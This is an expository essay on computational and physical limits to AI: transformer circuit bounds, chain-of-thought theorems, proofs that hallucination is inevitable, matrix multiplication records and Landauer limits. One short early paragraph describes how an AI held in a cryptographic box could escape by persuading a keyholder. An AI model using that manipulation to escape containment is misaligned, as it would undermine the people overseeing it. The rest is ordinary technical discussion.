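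AI would benefit most in Algorithmica. Computers could find a proof of any theorem in roughly the time it takes to read one, and could learn any task from examples of a human expert's work. But progress in AI doesn't require Algorithmica. Even in Cryptomania, most problems that arise in science and industry could be easy in practice, because Cryptomania requires only that people can deliberately create some hard problems.

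In Heuristica, long chains of discovery could become extremely slow. Suppose each solution leads to the next problem, and solving a problem takes twice as long as it took to reach it. If the first problem takes a day to think up, it takes two more days to solve, so the second is reached after three days. Solving that one takes six more, for a total of nine. The total triples with each solution, and after twenty it is about 3.5 billion days. Impagliazzo also warns that a method that works on most circuits might fail on the most compact ones, which are the ones a chip designer wants. A system looking for the best possible version of its own hardware could have the same difficulty.

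Strong encryption is also not enough by itself to contain an AI. *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists ways the National Security Agency gets around encryption without breaking the mathematics, such as intercepting computers in the post to add hidden hardware, stealing keys and planting weaknesses in software. Similarly, an AI inside a cryptographic box could persuade someone who has the key instead of trying to factor a huge number.

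### What a small advantage is worth

Even when extra computing improves an answer only slightly, the improvement may be valuable. Gwern's examples include a horse that wins by a fraction of a second and a delivery company that removes the last 1–2% of waste from its routes. If its rivals' profits are only a few per cent of revenue, that saving could decide which company survives.

Small advantages also add up over repeated contests. A player who wins 55% of games, with no draws, wins about 59% of five-game matches. The same player wins 84% of 101-game matches and almost all 1,001-game matches.

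Gwern illustrates this with Elo ratings, which measure chess players' strength. The world champion Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2882, and the program Komodo was rated 3358 in 2016. The Elo formula gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94 per game against Carlsen. Gwern treats this as a 94% chance of winning and calculates that Komodo would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. But an expected score isn't a probability of winning, because a draw counts as half a point. Komodo would also average 0.94 if it won 88% of games and drew the rest. It would then fail to win a match only if all five games were drawn, which would happen about once in 40,000 matches, so the correction doesn't weaken Gwern's conclusion in this case. The comparison is rougher in another respect, because programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs.

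This example concerns a large difference in skill, and it is about winning, which is different from achieving more. Small improvements can decide who has power without greatly changing what anyone can do. The delivery company that removes 2% of waste might take over its whole market, but customers would still get their parcels at nearly the same cost.

Gwern notes that a human has about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat's 760 million. He thinks each additional neuron probably brought less benefit than the one before, yet humans can do things cats can't, such as travel to the Moon. In his parable, a worm with 302 neurons argues that a creature with a thousand would gain almost nothing, because finding the best way through a maze is exponentially hard. Any argument from hardness that would also have ruled out human abilities must be wrong somewhere. But we can't infer from this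 comparison how much more a larger mind would gain, because humans also differ from cats in having language, hands and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge.

Some tasks leave little or no room for improvement. Computers play checkers perfectly, and they may be approaching perfect play in chess. The best chess programs now draw with each other so often from the normal starting position that organisers of computer championships make them start from positions that favour one side.

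## Do today's language models face tighter limits than computers in general?

The hardness results apply to every computer, but a language model might face further limits because of how it works. It is a program that extends a text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word (a "token"). Theorists have proved that the usual design, the transformer, solves fewer problems than an ordinary computer if it has to answer immediately. Others claim that language models must always make things up, or that no machine can learn to behave like a person.

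### A fixed number of rounds

A transformer turns each token of its input into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's list using information from other tokens' lists, which it gathers through a process called attention. A layer can update all the lists at the same time, but it can't start until the layer below it has finished. A model with 100 layers therefore does 100 rounds of work to produce each token, whether the question is "What is 2 + 2?" or a page of logic, although a longer input adds work to each round.

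Theorists compare this kind of computation to a circuit, a network of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output, which is the number of steps that must happen one after another. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with the same fixed depth for every input length and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of that length. These circuits may use AND, OR and NOT gates, and majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.

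Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain why a transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in TC0. A circuit can imitate each layer with a few levels of gates, so a fixed number of layers needs only a circuit of fixed depth. The majority gates compute the averages that attention uses. The result assumes the model's numbers have about log n digits for an input of length n. With a fixed number of digits, the model can do even less.

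TC0 includes adding, multiplying and sorting numbers. Many tasks in which each step depends on the result of the previous one are probably outside TC0, but nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than P.

### Five cups

Suppose a list of instructions rearranges a row of five numbered cups, and the task is to work out their final order. One instruction might swap the first and third cups, and another might move the last cup to the front. Only 120 orders are possible, so a person can easily keep track, but they need a thousand steps to follow a thousand instructions.

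A team could finish sooner, because any two rearrangements in a row amount to a single rearrangement. For a thousand instructions, 500 people could each combine two neighbouring instructions into one, then 250 people could combine the results in pairs, and so on for 10 rounds. A million instructions would take 20 rounds. The number of rounds grows slowly, but with enough instructions this method needs more rounds than any given transformer has layers.

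A fixed-depth shortcut exists for four cups. For five, David Barrington's work in the 1980s implies that such a shortcut would also work for every problem in NC1, a class most experts believe is larger than TC0. If they are right, no transformer can solve the five-cup problem in one pass for lists of every length.

In practice this limit may be loose. A model with 100 layers that completed one round of combining every five layers could handle a million instructions. The theorem rules out a single model that works for all lengths, but implies little about any particular length. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) mentions other limits, for multi-layer text generators, that don't rely on unproven assumptions about circuits. These limits depend on how much information each layer can carry, so a wider model can handle larger cases.

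### Writing down the steps

A model can avoid the limit on rounds by writing intermediate results before it answers, called a chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass. In the cups problem, the model can write down the current order after each instruction. Each step then only has to apply one of 120 possible rearrangements to one of 120 orders, and a table of 14,400 entries covers every case. A thousand instructions take about a thousand small steps.

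Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, work out how a transformer's reach grows with the number of tokens it writes before answering:

| Intermediate tokens, for an input of length n | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Only problems that need working memory of about log n |
| About n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve in one reading of the input, such as the cups, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
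| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

Kolaitis and Sengupta place chains of length log n in TC0 itself, so on either account a very short chain adds little.

Merrill and Sabharwal show that long chains are this powerful by describing a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, writing one token for each step. The token records what the machine wrote and which way its head moved. The transformer has no tape, so it has to reconstruct the symbol under the head. It adds up all the past movements to find the head's position, then looks up what the machine wrote the last time the head was there. Conversely, an ordinary computer can take roughly t² + n² steps to imitate a transformer that writes t tokens on an input of length n, so a chain of polynomial length can't solve any problem outside P.

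The proof uses an idealised form of attention and numbers that become more precise as the text gets longer. But Kolaitis and Sengupta report a 2026 proof that transformers with the usual form of attention can imitate any Turing machine if their chains of thought can be arbitrarily long. The remaining obstacle is the amount of computation required. Merrill and Sabharwal expect that running a large model a polynomial number of times will often be infeasible.

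In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) prove that however long a chain of thought is, a longer one lets transformers solve more problems. For instance, on inputs of length n, transformers can solve some problem in about n^1.01 steps that no transformer can solve in a number of steps proportional to n. The proof starts from the time hierarchy theorem, which implies that transformers can do more in t⁹ steps than in t, because transformers and Turing machines can imitate each other with moderately many extra steps. Le and colleagues then suppose that a slightly longer chain never helps. By padding inputs with blank symbols, they show that lengthening the chain slightly again wouldn't help either, and repeating the argument eventually contradicts the gap between t and t⁹. Ordinary computers can also solve more problems with more time, so needing longer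 chains for some problems is not a weakness specific to transformers.

*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) gives minimum chain lengths for three tasks, including deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains more 1s than 0s, and whether a route connects two points in a network. In its model of how language models pass information along, each task needs a number of reasoning tokens at least proportional to the size of the input. In experiments, leading reasoning models used roughly that many tokens and failed when the researchers allowed them fewer. However, a single majority gate can compare the numbers of 0s and 1s, so for that task the limit comes from the paper's stricter model and not from TC0.

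A proof that a transformer could solve a problem also doesn't show that training will produce one that does. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) cites a proof by Malach that far simpler predictors than transformers can imitate Turing machines if they write enough intermediate steps, so being universal is a weak requirement. It also cites results showing that learning can be hard when the example chains come from several sources. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* reports that an analysis of more than 100 papers found that written reasoning helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic tasks, and made little difference or even did harm on common-sense questions.

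### Memory and tools

Every real model can take only a limited length of text into account, so its chain of thought cannot grow forever. External memory removes this restriction, because a model that can store notes in files and read them back can keep working after its early reasoning no longer fits. In 2023 Dale Schuurmans showed that a language model with unlimited external memory can imitate any Turing machine.

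Tools that run code help even more in practice. A model can solve the cups problem by writing a program of about ten lines, which an ordinary computer will run on a million instructions in about a second. The model's layers then limit only which programs it can write correctly, and the model and computer together have the same limits as any other computer. They still can't solve the halting problem, and NP-hard problems remain hard for them.

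### A truth designed to defeat the model

People say a language model "hallucinates" when it produces a plausible but false statement. Several papers claim to prove that hallucination is inevitable, but they define it differently.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, consider a world where every question has one correct answer. In their definition, a model hallucinates if at every stage of its training there is at least one question that it would answer incorrectly. Their proof resembles Turing's:

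1. Take any collection of models that a program can list, and number them, counting each stage of training as a separate model.
2. Number all the possible questions too.
3. Let the correct answer to question 1 be anything other than model 1's answer, let the correct answer to question 2 be anything other than model 2's, and so on.
4. Every model on the list is now wrong about at least one question.

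A small change to the third step makes every model wrong about infinitely many questions. If the correct answer to each question n differs from the answers of all the first n models, model 1 is wrong about every question, model 2 about every question after the first, and so on.

The proof constructs the "correct" answers from the models' answers, so that every model on the list gets some wrong. A program can compute these correct answers, so some model that isn't on the list gets all of them right. The theorem shows that no training method can learn every possible truth, much as Putnam showed that no program can learn to predict every computable pattern. This limit applies to any learner that is a program, whatever its architecture, and to people if brains are computers. The theorem gives no reason to think that the facts of our world are among those a given model cannot learn.

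A model can be wrong about infinitely many questions and still make errors very rarely. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this point. Whatever mix of questions people ask, some finite list covers 99.9% of what they will ask. A model that answers everything on the list correctly is wrong at most one time in a thousand, even if it is wrong about every other question.

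Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. A model can decline any number of questions, but if it answers even one outside its training data, some possible truth makes that answer wrong. They also say that the theorem doesn't apply to a model that can consult a database, because the database gives it information about the truth that wasn't in its training examples. This is correct for sources that depend on the facts, such as an up-to-date train timetable. The theorem still applies to a model with a calculator, because the two together are just another program, and the same construction works against it.

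### Facts that appear only once

A 2024 theorem by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala is more relevant to everyday errors. According to Xu and colleagues, it shows that calibrated models must hallucinate at some minimum rate, even if their training data contain no errors. Hallucinating here means generating a false statement of fact, and a model is calibrated, roughly, if the probabilities it gives to statements match how often such statements occur.

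The proof concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of obscure people. Suppose a fifth of the birthday statements in the training text give a birthday mentioned only once. An estimate that Good published in 1953 and credited to Turing implies that about a fifth of the birthday statements in new text will give birthdays that were not in the training text. A calibrated model will produce such unfamiliar birthdays about as often as new text does. It has no information about which dates are right, so nearly all of these birthdays will be false.

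This limit comes from the goal of imitating text, not from the transformer, so it would apply to any system that imitated the text equally well. A model can avoid the limit by looking up the birthday or by answering "I don't know", which is more honest but imitates the text less closely.

Kalai, Vempala and two co-authors extended the argument in 2025 to other kinds of errors. Anyone can use a language model to sort statements into true and false by accepting those it gives a high enough probability. If the training data don't allow anyone to sort the statements reliably, the model must sometimes generate false ones. The researchers also argued that hallucinations persist partly because most tests give no credit for "I don't know". On a test that gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong or missing one, a model with a 30% chance of being right gains 0.3 points on average by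 guessing. If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would lose 0.4 points on average, so abstaining would be better.

### Tasks that cost too much

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, base their argument on the number of operations in one pass through a transformer. They estimate this at about N² × d for an input of N tokens, where d is the length of the list of numbers representing each token. A small Llama model always used 109,243,372,873 operations on a 17-token input, whatever the question. They argue that a model can't correctly carry out a task that requires more operations than it performs, and they count its answer as a hallucination even if it happens to be right. Using the time hierarchy theorem, they conclude that models must fail at tasks that take n³ steps or more, and can't reliably check each other's work on such tasks.

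The main problem with this argument is that N² × d measures the computation in one pass, and a model makes a new pass for every token it writes. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem implies that for any problem solvable in n³ steps, some transformer solves it with a long enough chain of thought. Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit, because each pass still does the same amount of computation and the token budget is too small for many complex tasks. But they overlook that the computation adds up across passes. Their point about the budget is fair for large tasks, but how large a task must be depends on the size of the budget.

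The total number of operations is also rarely the obstacle. Multiplying two 17 × 17 tables of numbers by the school method takes 4,913 multiplications, far fewer than the 109 billion operations the Llama model performs on 17 tokens. A transformer is more likely to fail because a task needs too many steps in sequence, as with the cups, or because it never learned the method in training.

Sikka and Sikka's example of checking is to verify that a delivery route is the shortest by comparing it with every other route. Cook's team proved that a tour of 85,900 points was optimal without comparing it with every other tour. Many answers are also far easier to check than to find, including mathematical proofs written in Lean. Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together, or a model combined with other software, can do more than one model alone. A model could also decline a task that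 is too large for it, which their theorem doesn't cover.

### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, make a much broader claim. They say they have proved that creating human-like intelligence by machine learning is intractable, whatever the architecture or training method. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any method of learning that anyone will ever invent. She can draw as many examples as she likes, each consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it. Her task, "AI-by-Learning", is to find a program, no longer than some maximum length, that chooses human behaviour slightly more often than chance. She needn't succeed every time, as long as her chance of success isn't negligible.

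The proof shows that a fast method for her task would also solve a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The puzzle provides strings of 0s and 1s, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program predicts them noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to determine which. It sounds easy, but Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable, on standard assumptions. The argument then runs as follows:

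1. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method that always works.
2. Give it the labelled strings as if they were situations and human behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on new strings, and repeat the whole process several times.
4. If the best of these programs clearly beats chance, a perfect program exists. If not, none does.
5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so no such learning method exists.

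Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. They call existing systems "decoys", which seem human only until someone tests them rigorously.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to the second step. A method that learns human behaviour needn't work on the strings in the puzzle, which have nothing to do with people. The proof requires a method that works for every source of examples a fast program could generate, but the conclusion is about only one source, human behaviour. Guerzhoy compares this to calling a specific SAT formula hard because SAT is hard in general.

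He also shows that the proof would apply equally to tasks that machines can already learn. If we replace human behaviour with the labels of the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection, the mathematics stays the same. Learning to recognise those photographs would then be intractable, but neural networks have done it since 2012. The same argument would even apply to learning whether an image is brighter or darker than a fixed level.

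This objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. Language models also appear to meet the proof's very low standard, at least for writing. Given the start of a human-written text, a model that chooses among 50,000 tokens correctly predicts the next one far more often than one time in 50,000. Van Rooij and colleagues also grant for the sake of argument that the mind is a kind of computation, so if their proof applied to human behaviour, it would apply to children's learning too, yet children do learn to behave like people. The proof doesn't apply to them because a child's brain only has to learn the kind of behaviour that people actually produce, and a machine doesn't need to learn anything more general.

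Guerzhoy doesn't claim that human behaviour is easy to learn, but he thinks a repaired proof would have to describe its distribution mathematically and show that it is hard to learn even for methods whose built-in assumptions suit it. One possible approach uses the fact that people can carry out algorithms whose results are impossible to predict. If someone encrypts messages by hand with a secret key used only once, no learner can predict what she will write. But other people can't predict it either, so a machine that failed to do so would be no less human-like.

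## How much better could algorithms and hardware still get?

Van Rooij and colleagues tried to prove a lower bound, the least computation that any possible method would need. Only a lower bound can show that an algorithm can't be improved. For most problems, the best known method needs far more computation than the proved minimum, and the true minimum could lie anywhere in between.

### Sorting

Sorting is one of the few problems for which we know the minimum number of steps required. Suppose a program has to put a million names in alphabetical order and can learn about them only by comparing two at a time. Each comparison has two possible results, so, as in the guessing game, k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders. To distinguish all the possible orders of a million names, any method needs about 18.49 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, which dates from 1945, sorts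 each half of the list separately and then merges the halves. It never needs more than 18.96 million comparisons, so even a superintelligence could not cut that number by more than about 2.5%.

But the bound applies only to programs that sort by comparing items. If the list consists of a million six-digit numbers, a program can put them into ten piles by their last digit, collect the piles in order, and repeat with each digit to the left. This sorts the list in six passes and six million moves, without comparing any two numbers.

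### Multiplying matrices

Most of the work of training and running neural networks is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The school method for two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications, or eight for 2 × 2 matrices, because the result has n² entries and each is a sum of n products. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications and some extra additions. His method also works when the four entries are themselves matrices, so a program can split a large matrix into four blocks, split each block again, and save an eighth of the multiplications at every level.

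Strassen's method, applied recursively, multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to do it with 48 when the entries are complex numbers. AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores each new version automatically, and builds on the best ones. Abraham Waksman's 1970 method needs only 46 multiplications, but it assumes that a × b equals b × a. This is not generally true of matrices, so his method can't be applied recursively to larger matrices, whose blocks are themselves matrices. AlphaEvolve's method doesn't need that assumption, and applying it recursively to matrices with 1,024 rows takes about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

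Researchers measure progress on large matrices by the exponent, the power of n at which the work grows. The result has n² entries to fill in, so the exponent can't be below 2. Zadeh (2026), in *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization*, lists the records up to early October 2026, apart from OpenAI's:

| Date | Exponent is at most | Doubling n multiplies the work by |
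|---|---|---|
| School method | 3 | 8 |
| 1969 | 2.807 | 7 |
| 1981 | 2.522 | 5.7 |
| 1990 | 2.3755 | 5.19 |
| August 2026 | 2.3712 | 5.17 |
| October 2026 (OpenAI) | 2.25 | 4.76 |

The record for the matrix multiplication exponent hardly moved for 36 years. In August, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered it from 2.371339 to 2.371177. OpenAI then released preprints that lowered it below 2.258 on 24 September and to 2.25 (9/4) on 2 October. Zadeh's paper, dated 6 October, improves the fifth decimal place of the older record.

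Progress was slow because of the limits of the laser method, a technique Strassen introduced in the 1980s. It starts from a different algebraic calculation that takes unusually little work, and finds many small matrix products hidden inside repeated copies of it. These products overlap, and a label that marks rows in one may mark columns in another, so they don't fit together into a single large product. The method discards enough of them to separate the rest. In 2015 Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved that a broad version of this method, applied to the usual starting calculation, could never bring the exponent below 2.3078. According to *More Asymmetry Yields Faster Matrix Multiplication* (2024), the work of the past decade or so had aimed to get closer to that number.

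OpenAI's model found a way to combine the overlapping products. As Li (2026) explains in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, the technique adds an auxiliary polynomial multiplication, which requires little extra computation and allows the small products to be merged into a larger one. Applied to Strassen's original starting calculation, this step alone lowers the exponent from 2.479 to 2.322. Also using polynomial multiplication as the starting calculation lowers it to 2.25. The 2015 theorem was correct, but it limited only what a particular method could achieve, and the new argument falls outside its assumptions.

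A stall in self-improving software can also be mistaken for a fundamental limit. Yampolskiy describes a program that speeds up other programs and is then run on itself. The first run might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and soon further runs would gain nothing. By then the program has made all the improvements its own method can find, but a different method might still find large ones.

The 2.25 result looks solid. Li gives a shorter proof, *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) extends it to every number system in which division works, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) offers an elementary version. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026) cites a formalisation in Lean by Filmus. The result also speeds up other algorithms, at least in theory. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) shows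 that one new method for satisfiability needs less computation whenever someone proves a better bound for rectangular matrices.

These results don't make today's computers faster, because the methods behind the recent records have such large overheads that nobody uses them. The exponent describes how the number of operations grows for very large n. As Zadeh notes, you can't tell from it how large a matrix must be before the new method is faster.

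### A floor at the same height?

On 24 November OpenAI released another preprint, claiming that 2.25 is also the minimum exponent. According to iXBT's *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), the claim is that any fixed sequence of arithmetic operations that multiplies two n × n matrices must include at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, however many additions it uses. For n = 10,000, that is 500 million operations, five times the number of entries in the result.

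This surprised specialists because nobody had proved that the matrix multiplication exponent must be greater than 2, and *Partial and weighted matrix multiplication* (2024) describes 2 as the conjectured true value. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the prospect of proving that the exponent is greater than 2 at all struck Aaronson most.

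The proof connects matrix multiplication to a simpler problem, checking whether a list contains any repeats. If the exponent were below 2.25, the faster multiplication could compress many networks that do this check into one. That network would be smaller than the proved minimum for the task, which is a contradiction.

Ryan Williams of MIT and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed that this minimum was itself a major new claim. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that, by their analysis, the preprint implies that a circuit of logic gates needs at least n × (log n)^a gates to check a list of size n, for some positive constant a. That is only slightly more than n, but nobody had proved that any comparable problem needs a number of gates that grows faster than its input. In Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática*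 (2026), Zamir says that if the chance of someone eventually settling P versus NP was 1% before, it might now be 5%.

By early December no independent expert had announced a full check of either claim. The Lean code covers a narrower version of the matrix theorem, without division, and Fakti.bg reports that the code doesn't fully verify the bound on circuits. The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims to have proved that the exponent is 2, which contradicts the matrix theorem, so at least one of those two proofs is wrong.

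If OpenAI's proof is right, the best possible growth rate is now known for matrix multiplication, as it already was for sorting. AI systems could still become much more efficient, because the bound applies only to exact multiplication of arbitrary matrices. Neural networks tolerate rounding, and designers can change a network so that it needs fewer or smaller matrix products.

### Why floors are hard to prove

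Yes-or-no functions of n bits far outnumber small circuits, so most of these functions need enormous circuits. *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026) puts the typical size at roughly 2ⁿ/n² gates, which is more than 10²⁶ for 100 inputs. But this counting argument doesn't identify any specific hard function. For functions that someone can specify and compute efficiently, the best lower bound the paper reports is about 3.1n gates, or about 310 for 100 inputs, which Jiatu Li and Tianqi Yang proved in 2021. For one encoding of satisfiability with three variables per condition, *A (17/7−o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (2026) claims a lower bound of about 2.4 gates per input bit. Most experts think the number of gates needed for this problem grows faster than any power of n.

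The usual technique for proving these bounds, gate elimination, shows why they are so small. For example, a circuit of AND and OR gates, with negations free, needs at least 3(n − 1) gates to determine whether an odd number of its n inputs are 1. If we fix one input at 0 or 1, at least three gates become redundant, and the remaining circuit solves the same problem for the remaining inputs. Repeating this until one input is left removes at least 3(n − 1) gates. Because the method counts only a few gates for each input, in this form it can only prove bounds that are small multiples of n. *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026) notes that researchers have proved much stronger bounds for circuits of constant depth.

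Two theorems explain why some other approaches fail. The first, from 1975, concerns oracles, hypothetical devices that instantly answer any question of one fixed kind. Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay described one oracle with which P would equal NP and another with which it would not. Turing's argument about halting still works if every program can consult the same oracle, and so does the proof of the time hierarchy theorem. Any proof that works whichever oracle the programs consult would give the same answer for both of these oracles, so it can't settle P versus NP. Researchers call this obstacle relativisation.

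The second theorem is about "natural proofs". In the 1990s Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich observed that most proofs of bounds on circuits use a property that most functions have but functions with small circuits lack, and that a program can test quickly from a function's full table of values. Such a test would also distinguish truly random functions from the imitations that good codes produce. If those codes are secure, no such test exists for general circuits, so this method can't prove that a function has no small circuit. The codes' security is itself an example of the hardness that researchers want to prove.

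AI systems have begun to raise the proven minimum number of operations that some problems need, mostly by small amounts. One result in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from the n² entries of a matrix. Aaronson says in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that this result excites him most. It shows that an arithmetic circuit for the permanent needs a number of operations that grows at least as fast as n² log log n. The log log n factor is only about 4 when n is a million.

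### How fast algorithms have improved

The historical record is the best guide to how much room algorithms have had to improve, because there are so few strong lower bounds. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,000 papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, where a family is the set of methods for solving one problem. About half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved so much that people could use them in entirely new ways. For large problems, 43% had improved at least as fast as computer hardware.

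MIT's *How quickly do algorithms improve?* adds that algorithms matter more than hardware once problems involve billions of data points. Replacing a method that takes n² steps with one that takes n log₂ n reduces the number of steps by a factor of about 100 for a thousand items. For a billion items, the factor is about 33 million, far more than any single hardware upgrade provides.

A family of algorithms may have stopped improving because it reached a proven lower bound, as comparison sorting did, or because nobody had the right idea, as happened with matrix multiplication after 1990. By October 2026 it was clear that the matrix multiplication exponent had not been close to its limit that summer, although anyone judging only by the rate of progress would have thought it was.

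Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that gains from algorithms were 50–100% as large as gains from hardware, and that they mostly came in small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve over years. AlphaEvolve's practical results in 2025 fit this pattern. Google reported that the system had found a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of the computing capacity of the company's data centres, and a faster way to divide up matrix products that cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. Such savings are worth a lot to Google, but a system would need about 70 successive 1% savings to halve its training time.

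### Training AI with less computing

For AI itself, the most relevant measure is how much computing it takes to train a model to a given standard. A study of more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, quoted in the online discussion *revisiting algorithmic progress*, found that this amount halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Training therefore became about 2.8 times more efficient each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3 times.

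More recent estimates are higher and further apart. The research institute Epoch AI estimated the yearly gain at about 6 times, with a range from 1 to 50. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, estimated 16 to 60 times. Over three years, a yearly gain of 2.8 times compounds to about 22 times, a yearly gain of 6 times to 216 times, and a yearly gain of 60 times to 216,000 times.

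The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The older study looked at how well models predict text, whereas scores on reasoning tests can rise much faster. Scher's figures are for catching up to a level that a leading model has already reached. Developers who are catching up can train on stronger models' answers and copy methods that others have tested. Reaching a new level first may be much less efficient. Some improvements also save more in large models than in small ones, so the result depends on the size of the models compared.

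No theorem sets a useful minimum for the computing needed to train an AI system, but the human brain shows that a fairly small amount can be enough. A common rough estimate is that a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a person becomes an expert after about 10²⁴ operations, several hundred times fewer than the largest AI training runs of 2025 used. This comparison may make the brain look more efficient than it is, because it leaves out the evolution that produced much of the brain's design. But there is no reason to think that brains learn as efficiently as physics allows.

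Using comparisons of this kind, the research group Forethought estimated in 2025 that once AI systems can do all AI research, the efficiency of AI software could rise by a factor of 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ before reaching its limits. The top of that range is ten billion times the bottom, so the estimate is very uncertain, but even the bottom would be a millionfold improvement.

### The physical budget

Physics limits how far hardware can improve. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) uses this formula as one of several physical caps on self-improving AI.

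A typical AI chip of the mid-2020s uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each arithmetic operation, more than 200 million times the minimum for erasing one bit, known as Landauer's limit. Even if every operation had to erase a thousand bits, chips could become about 200,000 times more efficient. The limit applies only to erasing, so a computer that never discarded information could in principle use even less energy, although nobody has built a practical one.

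Engineering limits are much closer. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that conventional silicon chips could become only about 200 times more energy-efficient. Jafari and colleagues also consider power supply, cooling and how fast data moves between memory and processor, any of which can constrain a data centre long before Landauer's limit does.

Physics also limits speed. Hans Bremermann argued in 1962 that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second, which he calculated by dividing its total energy, mc², by Planck's constant. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated a ceiling of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second for a one-kilogram computer. To reach it, the computer would have to turn all of its mass into usable energy, and if it filled a litre it would run at about half a billion degrees. A present-day AI chip does around 10¹⁵ operations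 per second, about 35 orders of magnitude below this ceiling. A brain is about as far below it, so the ceiling is no reason to expect machines to stop near the human level.

Exponential growth quickly exceeds even these enormous numbers. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Bremermann's rate for the Earth's 4.5-billion-year history, could process about 10⁹² bits. If it tested one case per bit, it could search about 2³⁰⁶ cases, which is every combination of 306 yes-or-no choices. Adding one more choice would double the number of cases and require a second Earth or another 4.5 billion years. Landauer's limit is even stricter. If testing each case erased a single bit at room temperature, the Sun's entire energy output for a year would be enough to test every combination of only about 181 choices.

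A better method increases the number of choices a computer can handle far more than better hardware does. With a method that needed 1.1ⁿ steps instead of 2ⁿ, the Earth-sized computer could handle about 2,200 choices. With one that needed n³ steps, a laptop doing a billion steps per second could handle 44,000 choices in a day. Whether such methods exist depends on the problem. Many practical satisfiability problems have shortcuts, but an ideal code has none, so even the Earth-sized computer couldn't break one with a key a few bits longer than 306 bits.

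## How much can any reasoner learn or predict from limited data?

No computer or algorithm can supply missing data, as the example of the witness and the eight drawers showed. Information theory gives the minimum amount of data needed to answer a question. Chaos theory explains why some forecasts need more precise data than anyone can collect.

### Counting experiments

Suppose exactly one of N equally likely hypotheses is true. To identify it with certainty, a reasoner needs log₂ N bits of information. For a million hypotheses this is 19.93 bits. A yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit, so finding the true hypothesis can take twenty questions, as in the guessing game.

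A yes-or-no question removes at most 1 bit of uncertainty when averaged over its possible answers, though a lucky answer can remove far more. If a number is picked at random from one to a million, a player who asks "Is it one?" and hears "yes" gains nearly 20 bits, but this happens in only one game in a million.

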